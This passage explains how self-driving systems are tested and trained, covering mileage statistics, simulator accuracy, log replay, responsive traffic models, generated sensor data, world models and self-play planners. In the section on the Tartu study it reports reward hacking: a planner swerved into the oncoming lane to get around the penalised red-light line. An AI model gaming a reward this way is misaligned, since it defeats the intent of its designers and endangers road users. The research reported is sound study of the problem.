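A large fleet also reaches the RAND mileages sooner. At 4 million miles a week, 275 million miles takes about 16 months, although 8.8 billion would still take 42 years. RAND's conclusion that the task was impossible applied to proving safety before release. An operator already in service, such as Waymo with more than 200 million driverless miles, can gather evidence that no test fleet could, but its passengers and other road users bear the risk while it does so.

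### Why simulated miles do not count towards the total

Simulated miles do not count in the same way as the miles in the table, even though tens of billions of them would exceed most of its figures. The n in the formula counts miles drawn from the real road, while simulated miles come from whatever mix of events the simulator produces.

Suppose a driving system completes 100 billion simulated miles without a death. By the formula, its death rate in the simulator is at most about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ per mile, hundreds of times lower than the human rate. But if the simulator leaves out one kind of event that would kill someone every 100 million miles, the system is only about as safe on real roads as a human driver. Another 100 billion simulated miles would not reveal the omission, because more simulation reduces the error due to chance but not the error due to differences between the simulator and real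 roads.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues argue that checking a simulator against the road is as hard as checking the driving system itself. Suppose a driving system π has an accident rate of p on the road and p̂ in the simulator, and the two have been shown to differ by less than 10⁻⁹. The developers then replace π with a new version, π′, which with a probability of 10⁻⁸ does something odd that confuses human drivers and causes a crash. The simulator may not model how people respond to that action, because π never took it and so the earlier check gave no reason to include it. If the simulator omits this response, its accident rate for π′ will be off by 10⁻⁸, ten times the error allowed for π.

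This proves that a simulator's accuracy for one driving system does not guarantee its accuracy for another, but not that simulators are usually wrong or that a small change to the software causes a large error. Developers can also test parts of a simulator separately, such as braking distances or the way a camera responds to glare, with far fewer than 275 million miles of driving. Simulated human behaviour in rare situations is much harder to check, because those situations occur so seldom that few recordings of them exist.

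*Unveiling Uniform Shifted Power Law in Stochastic Human and Autonomous Driving Behavior* (Chen, Huang and colleagues, 2025) reports that current models of driving often fail to reproduce realistic collision rates even after researchers have fitted them to real data, largely because they represent rare, extreme behaviour poorly. It proposes a simple curve with one or two parameters that describes both human and automated driving, including these extremes. If the curve holds, developers could estimate some rare behaviour from more common behaviour. That would still be an extrapolation, and it would not cover kinds of event that have a different cause.

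### Targeted tests and mathematical guarantees

Defenders of simulation reply that testers don't need to simulate billions of uneventful miles. They can make dangerous situations more frequent and then weight each result by how rare the situation is on the road, a technique called importance sampling. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) used it in a simulated motorway scene and produced 2 to 20 times as many rare events as ordinary random sampling. A 20-fold increase would reduce 8.8 billion simulated miles to 440 million.

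This answers the complaint about cost but not the one about mismatch, because the weights require knowing how often each situation occurs on real roads. O'Kelly and colleagues say the result is meaningful only to the extent that this distribution can be estimated. Arief, Bai and colleagues (2021) warn in *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* that general-purpose versions of the method can badly underestimate a risk while every standard check looks normal. They propose a version that gives a cautious upper limit on the risk instead, but it also assumes the distribution of situations is known.

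Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues would replace much of the testing with proof. They define rules for keeping a safe distance and yielding, and argue that a car which follows them will never cause a crash, though others may still crash into it. The sensors would then need statistical testing, but the planning would not. They calculate that if a car has at least two independent subsystems to detect each object, about 100,000 hours of recorded driving would be enough to support a target of one death per billion hours. That figure depends on the subsystems failing independently. Fog that defeats the cameras and weakens the lidar at the same time would undermine it, and only data from the road can show how often that happens.

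## How driving simulators work

The value of a simulated test depends on how much of the scene the simulator copies from a recording and how much it generates. The simplest technique copies everything except the car under test, and the newest generates the whole scene. Each step towards generating more of the scene removes one kind of error and introduces another.

| Technique | Input | Output | Main cost | Typical error |
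|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log replay | Recorded positions and speeds, and a map | The driving system's path through unchanged traffic | Collecting the recordings | Traffic ignores the driving system |
| Varying a recorded scene | One scene and a range for each variable | Hundreds or thousands of versions | Sorting through the results | Nobody varies what nobody thought of |
| Closed-loop simulation | A starting scene and models of other road users | Traffic that responds | Computing each road user's next move | Road users respond unrealistically |
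| Re-created sensor data | Camera and lidar recordings of a place | Images and lidar measurements from new positions | Rebuilding and drawing each scene | Surfaces that are distorted or guessed |
| Generative world model | Driving commands, a layout or text | A new scene with its sensor data | Computing, which rises with the length of the scene | Events that look right but are wrong |

### Log replay

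*Waymax* (2023) describes a simulator that Waymo built for researchers. The simulator starts from nine-second recordings of the position and speed of every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian in a scene, and uses the first second to put them in place. In log replay, the driving system then controls its own car for the remaining eight seconds, while everyone else follows their recorded paths.

Suppose a car cuts across three lanes of a freeway and ends up just ahead of a robotaxi. The robotaxi is travelling at 30 metres a second (67 mph), with a van 30 metres behind it, and both hold their speed. Engineers later replay the scene with new software, which brakes at 3 metres per second squared for two seconds. The robotaxi slows to 24 metres a second, and the gap to the van shrinks to 24 metres. The recorded van keeps its original speed, closes the gap at 6 metres a second and hits the robotaxi four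 seconds later. The test counts this as a crash, although braking may have been the safer choice and a real van driver would almost certainly have slowed down.

Bergamini, Ye and colleagues (2021), in *SimNet*, measured the effect at Lyft's driverless-car division. A planner that had learned by imitating human drivers had 60 rear-end collisions in log replay and 2 when the same planner was tested with traffic that responded to it. Some of the 60 were false alarms like the van, but others happened because the planner had failed to set off at a green light, which was a real fault.

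Replay also hid part of that fault. The planner had learned to wait at junctions until the cars around it moved. In a replay, those cars set off as they had when they were recorded, and the planner set off with them. When the surrounding traffic responded to the planner instead, that cue never came and the planner stayed where it was. Errors for excessive passivity rose from 32 to 124.

*ReactSim-Bench* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) collects 2,636 scenes in which a car departs from its recorded route and other drivers have to react. Replayed traffic collided with the car in 83.46% of them. This is far above the error rate in ordinary use because the researchers chose scenes that would cause a conflict. They also required that the other drivers could avoid the conflict by driving sensibly, so most of these collisions are weak evidence about how well the car under test drives.

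Log replay is useful when the car stays close to its recorded route, because no traffic model is more realistic than recorded traffic. It can also rank driving systems correctly while misjudging how often they crash. In the road-works tests by Ghosh and colleagues, the most aggressive planner crashed in 51.8% of scenes with replayed traffic and 39.1% with responsive traffic, while a cautious planner crashed in 2.2% and 1.8%. The five planners ranked in the same order by overall score in both tests. *NAVSIM* (2024) similarly reports that replacing replayed traffic with simple responsive cars had little effect on how well quick replay-based scores matched those from longer simulations.

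Researchers use the term "closed loop" inconsistently. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024), which presents a widely used simulator called nuPlan, applies it to any test in which the driving system moves its own car, even if the rest of the traffic is a recording. A "closed-loop" crash rate can therefore include false crashes like the one with the van.

### Varying a recorded scene

Engineers can create variations of a recorded event by changing its speeds, timings and positions. The Atlantic's *Inside Waymo's Secret World for Training Self-Driving Cars* (2017) gave the first outside account of how Waymo did this. Waymo's simulator at the time, Carcraft, began as a replay tool that engineers used to find out what the car would have done if a test driver had not taken over. By 2017 it held models of Austin, Phoenix and Mountain View, with 25,000 virtual cars driving at any time.

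Waymo's engineers called the method "fuzzing". For a four-way stop near Phoenix, they set a reasonable range for variables such as when each road user arrived, how long they stopped and how fast they moved. Carcraft then ran every combination, 800 in all. For the freeway scene, engineers might vary the speed and angle of the car cutting in, its distance from the robotaxi and the distance to the van. Five values for each of those four variables give 625 versions, and a fifth variable with five values raises the number to 3,125.

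Running simulated drives takes little effort compared with finding the few that matter. The Atlantic described engineers searching for runs in which the car got stuck, took too long to decide or braked outside the normal range. Dmitri Dolgov, then Waymo's vice president of engineering, said simulation had cut each cycle of changing and testing the software from weeks to minutes.

Waymo also staged events with real cars at Castle, a former air base in California. In one test, an employee cut in front of a Waymo car at 45 mph. The car did not have to brake as hard as the team wanted, so they repeated the manoeuvre from different angles. Waymo added about 20,000 scenarios from such tests to the simulator, so engineers could compare simulated braking and steering with that of real cars.

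If 40 of the 800 versions of the four-way stop ended in a crash, the car's real chance of crashing at that junction could be far below 5%, because the dangerous combinations might be extremely rare. The method also covers only the variables engineers choose to include. When the Atlantic's reporter asked about oil slicks, blown tyres and huge potholes, Dolgov said that Waymo could simulate them, but that physical tests might be better value for some.

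### Closed-loop simulation

Closed-loop simulation advances the scene in small steps, a tenth of a second each in the tests by Zhang and colleagues. Two programs take turns:

next state of the car = p(map, everything so far)

next state of everyone else = q(map, everything so far)

A driving simulator combines the driving system under test with a model of other road users. Both use the positions that have actually occurred in the simulation, so an unexpected action by the car affects what the other road users do next.

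In the freeway scene, suppose q gives the van a driver who reacts after one second and brakes as hard as the robotaxi did. The van travels at the higher speed for one second longer than the robotaxi, closes 6 metres of the 30-metre gap and then follows safely at 24 metres a second. If the driver is looking at a phone and takes more than five seconds to react, the van hits the robotaxi. The software under test is the same in both cases. The simulator no longer makes the van ignore the robotaxi, but the result now depends on an assumption about the van's driver.

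To address this problem, Waymo's SimulationCity, introduced in 2021, draws a driver's response at random from a distribution based on real driving. Waymo's *Simulation City* gives the example of a tailgater at a junction. Most tailgaters brake in time, so a simulator that always picked the typical response would never include the distracted driver who does not. SimulationCity's sources included American crash records and more than 20 million miles of driving by Waymo's own cars. Waymo says that the mix of simulated outcomes became closer to the real mix as it ran more variations, but the announcement gives no figures for how close it came.

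SimulationCity also generated whole trips, such as a 20-minute ride across San Francisco or an 11-hour truck journey from Phoenix to Dallas. A test of a single left turn cannot show how long a trip takes or whether the pick-up goes smoothly. Waymo could also load the map of a city where its cars had never driven and use data collected elsewhere to estimate how people there might behave. This allows early testing, but the simulation would not include local driving habits that differ from those in the data.

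The simplest models of other drivers follow fixed rules. The responsive cars in *Towards learning-based planning* keep to the centre of their lane and adjust their speed to the vehicle ahead. The designers considered the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists "often uncooperative and thus hard to model", so the simulated ones do not respond at all, and a cyclist can ride into a robotaxi that has stopped for her.

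Other models learn from recordings. Bergamini and colleagues trained theirs on 1,000 hours of traffic and then placed a stationary car in the path of a moving one. The moving car stopped in time in 97% of scenes. Each frame took about 400 milliseconds to compute, which they considered acceptable because the simulation did not have to run in real time.

Responsive traffic can make a driving system look better than it is. When the planner failed to start at a green light, the simulated driver behind waited, so the rear-end collision that had exposed the fault no longer happened. The simulated drivers had also learned by imitation, and Bergamini and colleagues confirmed that these drivers shared the planner's habit of waiting for others to move. Some standoffs at junctions may therefore have lasted longer than they would among human drivers. *DriveE2E* (2025) keeps replayed traffic in its tests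 and lists unstable or unrealistic reactions among the drawbacks of responsive models.

### Re-creating camera and lidar data

In most Carcraft runs, engineers told the driving system what was around it, such as a pedestrian at a certain spot, instead of having it recognise anything itself. According to The Atlantic, they did this because earlier tests had convinced them that the system could identify pedestrians. This saved a great deal of computing, but these runs could not reveal cases where the software would have missed a pedestrian.

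A test of perception needs camera images and lidar measurements, which change as soon as the car leaves its recorded path. Once the robotaxi brakes on the freeway, for example, no recorded image shows the view from its new position at that moment. *UniSim* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), written mostly by researchers at the Canadian driverless-truck company Waabi, describes a program that generates the missing views from a single recorded drive. The program separates the fixed background from the moving vehicles and trains neural networks to represent the shape and appearance of each. Engineers can then move, remove or add vehicles. The recording may not show the far side of a truck, so the program estimates its appearance from what it has learned about other vehicles.

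To simulate a lidar measurement, the program follows a laser beam through the scene and examines points at distances t₁, t₂ and so on. Each point has an opacity α, from 0 for empty space to 1 for a solid surface. The measured distance D is a weighted sum:

D = w₁t₁ + w₂t₂ + …, where wᵢ = αᵢ × (1 − α₁) × … × (1 − αᵢ₋₁)

A point therefore gets less weight if something in front of it blocks the beam. Suppose the back of a truck has an opacity of 0.9 at 20 metres and 1 at 21 metres. The formula gives a distance of 20.1 metres. If the network wrongly places a faint haze with an opacity of 0.1 at 10 metres, the distance falls to 19.1 metres, and the driving system reacts as if the truck were a metre closer than it is. The program draws camera images with the same kind of weights, so the haze also blurs them.

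Such errors can change the result of a test. *RECAST* (2026) reports that one planner, which drives from images, got different closed-loop results depending on how the simulator drew the other vehicles. This makes it harder to interpret the findings of *RealEngine* (2025), which tested driving systems in re-created scenes. The systems coped with a stationary vehicle or sudden braking ahead, but in harder scenes, such as an aggressive lane change, they could fail to avoid a collision and sometimes barely reacted. The cause may be poor driving, but it may also be poor images, especially since a vehicle that cuts in sharply shows sides that the original recording may not have captured.

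Waabi has tried to measure the combined effect of all these errors. Urtasun (2025), in *Simulator realism*, describes how the company, which she founded, rebuilds a real drive in its simulator, lets the same software drive there and compares the two paths:

realism score = (1 − average relative distance) × 100

Waabi reports a score of 99.7%. In Transport Topics' *Waabi Says Virtual Robotrucks Give Real-World Results*, Urtasun explained that this means that when a truck advances 30 metres, the simulator predicts where everything will be to within 10 centimetres. Each comparison covers about 20 seconds, because no simulator can reproduce complex traffic for long. A truck at highway speed travels 600 metres in that time, so if the error grew in proportion, it would reach 2 metres, more than half the width of a lane.

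Jamie Shotton, chief scientist of the driverless-car company Wayve, called 99.7% "a strong result" but said its significance was unclear without technical details. An average can also hide failures in the cases that matter most. A simulator that matched 997 drives out of 1,000 perfectly and got the other three completely wrong, with a relative distance of 1, would also score 99.7%. The examples in Urtasun's post are lane changes and merges on highways.

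Waabi's method is still more informative than comparing overall statistics. Urtasun points out that a simulator could produce the right number of hard stops for the wrong reasons, such as crowds of imaginary pedestrians rather than scraps of tyre on a highway. Waabi says its sensor simulation runs in near real time, so computing speed need not prevent many paired tests. But each test needs a real drive for comparison, which rules out events that no truck has recorded.

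### Generative world models

A world model can generate scenes that were never recorded. In February 2026 Waymo introduced the Waymo World Model, based on Genie 3, a Google DeepMind model that generates interactive three-dimensional scenes. Genie 3 had been trained on a very large and varied collection of videos. Waymo trained it further to generate lidar measurements in the form that Waymo's sensors produce, along with matching camera images.

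Engineers can control the model with driving commands, a scene layout or text. In the freeway scene, a driving command could make the robotaxi brake instead of holding its speed. Changing the layout could move the other car, redraw the lanes or add a second van. A written instruction could turn a clear afternoon into a foggy night or create a new scene. The model can also convert an ordinary dashcam video into the camera and lidar data that a Waymo car would have collected in the same place.

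According to Waymo, methods that only reconstruct a recording break down visually when the simulated route differs too much from the recorded one, because the recording lacks the necessary views. The world model fills the gaps with generated detail. Longer scenes require more computing, and their quality is harder to keep stable. Waymo says a more efficient version achieves a "dramatic reduction in compute" for long scenes, but it has not given a figure.

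Waymo argues that training on a broad range of video lets its model generate situations that its fleet has never observed, such as a tornado, an elephant on the road or a cul-de-sac full of floodwater. Video can show what an elephant looks like and roughly how it walks, but ordinary video contains no lidar measurements, so the model has to infer how the animal would appear to that sensor. A video of a flood shows the surface of the water but often not its depth, which determines whether a car should drive on. Online video is also a poor guide to how often events happen, because people are more likely to film and share unusual ones.

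Koopman told Axios, in *Robotaxis are learning to drive in an AI-simulated world*, that even the best simulators cannot anticipate every random hazard. This is compatible with Waymo's claim, since a model can add many useful events without covering every hazard. His other objection is more serious: "You have AI talking to AI. Where's the ground truth?" Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former adviser to the American road-safety regulator, criticised companies that use simulated data both to build world models and to validate them.

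How strong their objection is depends on how the company uses the results. If a robotaxi drives into a generated flood, engineers can check whether the scene is plausible and look for the fault in the software. If the scene is inaccurate, they lose some time. If the robotaxi stops safely, they learn little unless the generated water resembles real water in the ways that affect the sensors. World models are therefore better for finding faults than for proving that none remain.

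The Decoder's *Waymo taps Google Deepmind's Genie 3 to simulate driving scenarios* noted that the February announcement included no benchmark results or independent evaluation. Waymo later told Axios that internal benchmarks showed "the highest level of realism to date", a claim outsiders cannot check. Waymo also cited its cars' safety record, but that record reflects the whole driving system and all its road experience, so it cannot show on its own how good the simulator is.

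Waymo does not treat simulation as a replacement for driverless miles. In August 2026 it wrote that a driving system "only truly matures when it is solely responsible for the driving task", however many billions of miles it has covered in simulation or under human supervision. The freeway scene illustrates Waymo's concern that simulation may oversimplify the road. A simulator that left out drivers who look at their phones would show a harmless stop instead of a crash.

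## Experiments with drivers trained in simulation

The simulators described so far mostly test existing driving software. Simulators can also train the software, and several groups have now trained planners on simulated driving with little or no human driving to copy, which is the closest that driving has come to AlphaZero.

### Why copying human drivers was not enough

The older approach is imitation learning, in which a neural network studies recorded scenes and learns to predict what the human driver did next. Training adjusts the planner π to reduce

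the average of L(π(S), a) over recorded scenes S

where a is the human's action and L measures how far the planner's choice differs from it. In training, every scene S comes from a human's drive. On the road, each scene results from the planner's own earlier choices, and small errors can carry the car into scenes that the recordings lack.

If a planner steers a car one degree off course at 30 metres a second (67 mph), the car drifts sideways by half a metre every second. Human drivers correct such a drift early, so few recordings show a car returning to its lane from a metre out of place. A planner trained on these recordings has few examples of recovery to copy, so its next choice is more likely to be wrong and the error grows.

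Errors add up much faster when a planner cannot recover from them. Suppose a drive lasts T steps and the planner has a chance ε of making an error at each step while the scenes are familiar. If it recovers from every error immediately, the expected number of wrong steps is εT. In the worst case it never recovers, so one error spoils every later step and the expected number is about εT²/2. Real planners fall between these two cases. With ten steps a second and an ε of one in 10,000, a one-minute drive contains an average of 0.06 wrong steps in the first case and about 18 in the second.

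Researchers differ on how much additional recordings would help. Rowe, Girgis and colleagues (2026) argue in *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* that the weakness is intrinsic to imitation and that more data alone does not remove it. Wang, Rahmani and colleagues (2026) write in *Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations* that robustness does improve, but only with much larger and more varied datasets.

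In *ChauffeurNet* (2018), Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale at Waymo found that 30 million examples of human driving were not enough to train a network by imitation alone. They added artificial examples in which the car had strayed from its path and had to return, along with penalties for collisions and for leaving the road. In *Imitation Is Not Enough* (2023), Lu, Fu and colleagues also started from human driving, but they combined imitation with reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards and penalties. The combination cut failures by more than 38% in the hardest scenes.

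### GigaFlow

Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues used no recordings of human driving in *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (2025). At Apple, they built GigaFlow, a simulator in which one neural network controls every road user and learns from what happens to all of them.

GigaFlow's simple world has eight maps of invented towns, with 136 km of road in total. The program stretches, skews and mirrors these maps into 128 variants. Up to 150 road users start in random places and head for random destinations. The network receives data, with some random noise, on the positions, sizes and speeds of nearby road users, the edges of the road and the state of the traffic lights, but no camera images.

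Each simulated car earns points for reaching its destination and for keeping to its lane. It loses points for collisions, leaving the road, harsh braking and running red lights. The program sets the weight of each reward and penalty at random for every car. A car with a low collision penalty drives aggressively, and a few cars will drive against the traffic. The network receives the weights of the car it is controlling but not those of the others, so it has to drive among cars whose priorities it can't observe. Up to 5% of cars occasionally fail to detect other vehicles, and up to 10% sometimes brake hard for no reason.

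A full training run covered 1.6 billion km (about a billion miles), or 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on one computer with eight graphics chips. It cost less than $8,000 at the cloud prices Cusumano-Towner and colleagues give. The computer simulated about 107 million miles a day, roughly 36 times Google's daily total in 2015.

Most of this driving was still uneventful, so the program discarded the dull parts. A second network predicted how many points a car would go on to earn, and the program compared that forecast with an estimate of the actual outcome:

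advantage = estimated outcome − predicted outcome

Training ignored any step whose advantage had an absolute value below 1% of a running average of the largest values. This removed about 80% of the steps and allowed the system to process experience 2.3 times as fast. The filter is one practical way to pick out the few informative examples, a difficulty that Liu and Feng raised.

Some skills appeared only after long training. In one test, an obstruction forced several motorway lanes to merge into one. After 100 million steps of experience, counted across all cars, the cars left their lanes and crashed. After five billion steps they could merge, but those in the leftmost lane usually failed. After 100 billion, equal to about 90 million km of driving, every car got through.

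### How well GigaFlow's planner drove

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested one planner on three outside benchmarks without further training, and it beat the previous best result on each. It scored 93.8 out of 100 on nuPlan. On Waymax it scored 99.2, while the recorded human drives could score at most 99.1. The team devised the Waymax scoring formula itself, and a difference of 0.1 points does not show that the planner drives better than the humans. The third benchmark uses CARLA, a simulator with hand-built towns. GigaFlow's training maps were variants of those towns, so the nuPlan and Waymax results are better evidence that the planner can handle unfamiliar streets.

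The team reviewed every collision in the two benchmarks built from real recordings. In nuPlan, the planner had 15 collisions in 1,118 scenes, and the team blamed none of them on the planner. Nine came from faulty starting positions or sensor noise, four from simulated pedestrians who walked into the car, and two from other vehicles that ran red lights. In Waymax, the planner had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenes, and the team judged five of them avoidable. The team was assessing its own planner, but it published videos of the collisions so that others could check.

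The best-known result came from a separate test inside GigaFlow, where the planner averaged more than 3 million km between incidents. American drivers average about 829,000 km for each crash reported to the police. The test was stricter than police statistics in that it also counted minor collisions and departures from the road, but it was much easier in other ways. Every other car was a copy of the same planner, and the team had set all the copies to put safety first and had reduced the random noise. The cars also averaged only about 20 km/h, judging by the team's figures for distance and time.

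The collision rate was much higher in the Waymax scenes, with at least one avoidable collision every 880 km or so. Each scene covers less than 100 metres, so all 44,097 add up to less than 4,410 km. These scenes probably contain more difficult encounters than ordinary driving, and the rule-based traffic sometimes behaved oddly. Neither figure is an estimate of the crash rate on real roads. They differ by a factor of more than 3,000, which shows how strongly a collision rate measured in simulation depends on the surrounding traffic and the choice of scenes.

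As the planner improved, extremely rare bugs in the simulator caused most of the remaining incidents. Some cars appeared to leave the road because the map files had gaps between lanes, sometimes less than a millimetre wide. The team had written both the simulator and the planner, so they could watch recordings of incidents, fix the bugs and train again, which they did many times.

### The attempt in Tartu

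In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving*, Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) of the University of Tartu in Estonia tested whether this approach could produce a planner for their own city. They used a publicly available simulator and a map of Tartu with 436 km of lanes. They trained two kinds of neural network, each about a tenth the size of GigaFlow's, for eight to ten days on a single chip.

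| | Tartu, Deep Sets network | Tartu, Transformer network | GigaFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated driving in training | 630 years | 57 years | 9,500 years |
| CARLA score, standard test routes | 30 | 29 | 93 |
| CARLA score, longer routes | 18 | 23 | 92 |
| Waymax score | 93.6 | 96.4 | 99.2 |
| Waymax scenes with a collision | 4.3% | 2.2% | 0.4% |

The CARLA score multiplies the share of the route completed by a penalty for infractions. The Transformer completed 84% of the standard routes, but its infractions cut the score by more than half. On Waymax, it collided about half as often as the Deep Sets network, despite training on an eleventh as much simulated driving. Years of simulated driving are therefore a poor measure of skill, even when comparing two networks from the same laboratory.

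The Tartu networks were smaller, had far less training and had not been trained in CARLA's towns, so these results do not show that GigaFlow's are wrong. Their training also included no penalty for ignoring stop signs, because the Tartu map does not distinguish these from the much more common give-way signs. The study is valuable because Sisask and colleagues examined the failures one by one.

Some of the red-light violations were cases of reward hacking, in which a learner earns its reward in a way the designers did not intend. The training simulator represented a red light as a line across the lane entering the junction and penalised any car that crossed it. The planner sometimes swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and went through the junction without a penalty. About 16% of the 110 violations that Sisask and colleagues reviewed happened this way. In most of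 the others, the car had already crossed the line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as an offence, but the training simulator did not. GigaFlow's planner rarely ran red lights, although its designers seem to have set up the lights and the penalty in much the same way. Sisask and colleagues could not explain the difference.

A review of 117 stop-sign violations found that in 62% there was nobody the car needed to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. In the remaining 14%, about 16 cases, it failed to stop and created a dangerous situation. The planner had apparently learned to avoid collisions without learning to stop at stop signs.

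A further test supports that interpretation. In 63 scenes, Sisask and colleagues sent two copies of the planner towards the same junction, one on the main road and one facing a stop line. The cars never collided, but the one on the main road gave way in 59% of the scenes. Hiding the stop lines changed the outcome in only one scene. Two copies can settle who goes first without stop lines, but a human driver on the main road would expect the other car to wait.

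Moving the planners between simulators also caused problems. Early versions took sharp bends faster than real tyres could manage, until the researchers limited the grip. The planners made no meaningful progress in CARLA until training included random variation in how strongly a car responded to steering and acceleration. The gap between simulation and reality is probably wider than the one between these two simulators, since both simplify the same things.

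### New cities

Wang and colleagues asked whether self-play could replace the human driving that companies collect before entering a new city. They began with a planner that had learned by imitation in Boston. In simulated Singapore, where traffic keeps to the left, it reached its destination in 42% of scenes. They then let copies of it practise on a map of Singapore, with a reward of 1 for reaching the destination and a penalty of 0.75 for a collision or for leaving the road. To keep the driving human-like, they also penalised departures from the Boston planner's habits:

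objective = reward − 0.08 × (difference from the Boston planner)

After the Boston planner practised in simulation on Singapore's streets, its success rate there rose to over 90%, without any recordings of human driving in Singapore. A planner that imitated 3,200 recorded scenes from Singapore succeeded only 55% of the time. Practising on Boston's streets instead helped much less, so the gain depended on having the new city's map. Planners that practised in Singapore without starting from the Boston planner also succeeded nearly every time, but they moved less like human drivers.

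Most of the improvement came from staying on the road. Off-road failures fell from 36% of scenes to 0.9%, and collisions fell from 3.9% to 0.7%. Each scene lasts nine seconds, so 0.7% still amounts to a collision about every 21 minutes. Wang and colleagues say they do not claim that the planner is ready for real roads.

In *TerraZero*, Wu, Rangesh and colleagues (2026) at the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition trained a planner in a more varied world than GigaFlow's. They point out that GigaFlow has no construction zones, crashed cars or jaywalkers, and that its trucks are just larger cars. Their simulator randomly adds such hazards to real street maps from several cities, so one map yields a practically unlimited number of scenes. The planner used no human driving data and learned to keep left on left-hand-traffic maps without explicit instruction. Wu and colleagues report that it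 was the first fully learned planner to lead both a standard nuPlan test and a test of rarer situations. That is good evidence that more varied practice helps, although the test of rarer situations includes some types that the designers had put into the training.

### From exact positions to cameras

All these planners receive a list of nearby objects, whereas a real car has to work out what is around it from sensor data. Generating realistic images for billions of steps would cost too much, so Rowe and colleagues divided the training into three stages. First, a "teacher" learned by self-play from exact positions. Then a "student" practised with crude images in which cars and pedestrians are plain boxes. Copies of the student controlled every car, and the teacher showed what it would have done in each scene:

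the average of L(student(S), teacher(S)) over scenes S that the students reach

This resembles the formula for imitation, but the scenes come from the student's own driving, including its mistakes, so it gets practice recovering from them. In the last stage, Rowe and colleagues retrained only the part of the student that interprets images, using real camera images paired with box versions of the same scenes.

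They tested it in HUGSIM, a simulator that re-creates camera images from recordings of real streets. The student scored 38.5 out of 100, against 35.7 for the same kind of network trained on human driving and 38.1 for a version with extra simulated data. Training with self-play therefore worked as well as training on human examples, or slightly better. However, the student's score was still low, and it completed only half of its routes on average.

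*DriveZero* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese carmaker Xiaomi, describes a similar division between teacher and student. The student scored 46.6 in HUGSIM. On NAVSIM, which scores short drives from recorded scenes, a version trained with extra simulated data scored 95.3 against 94.8 for the human driver. It scored higher overall because it made faster progress (92.5 to the human's 87.5), although it did slightly worse at avoiding collisions (99.2 to the human's perfect 100).

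Xiaomi's teacher also outscored the recorded human drives on nuPlan. When the surrounding traffic replayed its recorded movements, the teacher scored 95.2 and the human drives 93.5. When the traffic responded to the car, the scores were 94.3 and 80.3, but that comparison is less fair because a recorded drive cannot react to those responses.

| Work | What the planner receives | Human driving used in training | Did a car drive on a public road? |
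|---|---|---|---|
| Cusumano-Towner and colleagues (GigaFlow) | Positions, with noise | None | No |
| Sisask and colleagues (Tartu) | Exact positions | None | No, though that is the goal |
| Wang and colleagues (new cities) | Positions of nearby objects | Recordings from the first city | No |
| Wu and colleagues (TerraZero) | Positions | None | No, benchmarks only |
| Rowe and colleagues (cameras) | Camera images | No human paths to copy | No, benchmarks only |
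| *DriveZero* (Xiaomi) | Camera images | No human paths to copy; recorded scenes as starting points | Not established |

Xiaomi's engineers write that they use a self-play version of their teacher "for real-world deployment", but that phrase alone does not establish that a car drove on a public road, or how safely. They found that self-play brought little benefit on nuPlan. They suspect the benchmark is the reason, because its traffic follows simple rules and it does not reward handling more natural behaviour well.

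### What the simplified worlds leave out

Together, the experiments are strong evidence that self-play can teach traffic decisions, even though driving lacks the exact rules and clear score of a board game. Planners learned to merge, turn across traffic and get around obstacles without human examples to copy, but in simulations that left out much of what makes real driving difficult.

Perception is the largest omission from these simulations. *Pictura* (2026) points out that GigaFlow's planner relies on information that few, if any, on-board sensors could supply. GigaFlow gives each car a list of the 20 nearest road users and does not simulate objects blocking one another from view, so the list would include a child standing behind a parked van. A real car might not detect her until she stepped out. Sisask and colleagues also assume perfect observation, and say that they must add hidden objects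 and detection errors before their planner can work in Tartu.

A planner also cannot avoid what its simulator does not represent. CARLA represents each light pole as a box so large that it extends over the lane. Sisask and colleagues therefore left the poles out of the information given to the planner, which occasionally drove into them. GigaFlow represents every fixed obstacle as a parked vehicle. According to *SHRED* (2026), GigaFlow's pedestrians also follow the same equations of motion as its cars. *SHRED* models the motion of cars, cyclists and pedestrians separately, and TerraZero adds road works and crashed cars.

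Real people are the hardest missing element to add to a simulation. In Tartu's tests, the planner stopped for 39% of pedestrians waiting at a crossing. When the pedestrian was already walking, the planner drove across in front of them in 15% of scenes and passed behind them in 71%. The simulated pedestrians followed a fixed path, but a real one might freeze or turn back. *SPACeR* (2025) warns that planners that only maximise a reward may behave unpredictably and fail to coordinate safely with humans.

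Several groups have therefore gone back to using small amounts of human driving data, including Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026) in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*. Sisask and colleagues give a practical reason for doing so. They would like to reward their planner for giving way at a stop line, but have not found a general rule that a computer could use to tell whether a car gave way.

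## Experiments with simulated road users

It is hard to write a rule for giving way because it depends on what both drivers expect. Another road user's response to a car edging out of a side street depends on what the car does, local habits and whether that person is paying attention. Road users may also break the law, as when drivers run red lights or pedestrians cross between junctions. Recordings help, but they contain few examples of some types of road user. Wu and colleagues note that the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a large public collection of recorded traffic, contains very few cyclists.

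### Two cars at a narrow gap

Even in a simple encounter, copies of one simulated driver can develop a habit that humans do not share. Suppose a parked van blocks one lane of a narrow street, so that only one of two cars approaching from opposite directions can pass at a time. In many places, the driver whose lane is blocked is expected to wait.

In their simulator, Cornelisse and colleagues gave each car 1 point for reaching its destination and took away 1 for a crash. Their training also reduced the value of a point by 1% for every tenth of a second it took to earn. A car that waits three seconds therefore earns 0.99³⁰, or about 0.74 of a point. If two cars both wait indefinitely, neither earns anything.

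| Points for this car | The other car goes | The other car waits |
|---|---|---|
| This car goes | −1 | 1 |
| This car waits | 0.74 | 0 |

Each car does best by doing the opposite of the other. This happens under either of two conventions, in which the car in the blocked lane always waits or always goes first. Both give the cars an average of 0.87 points, so the human convention scores no higher than the other, and chance events early in training can determine which one the copies adopt.

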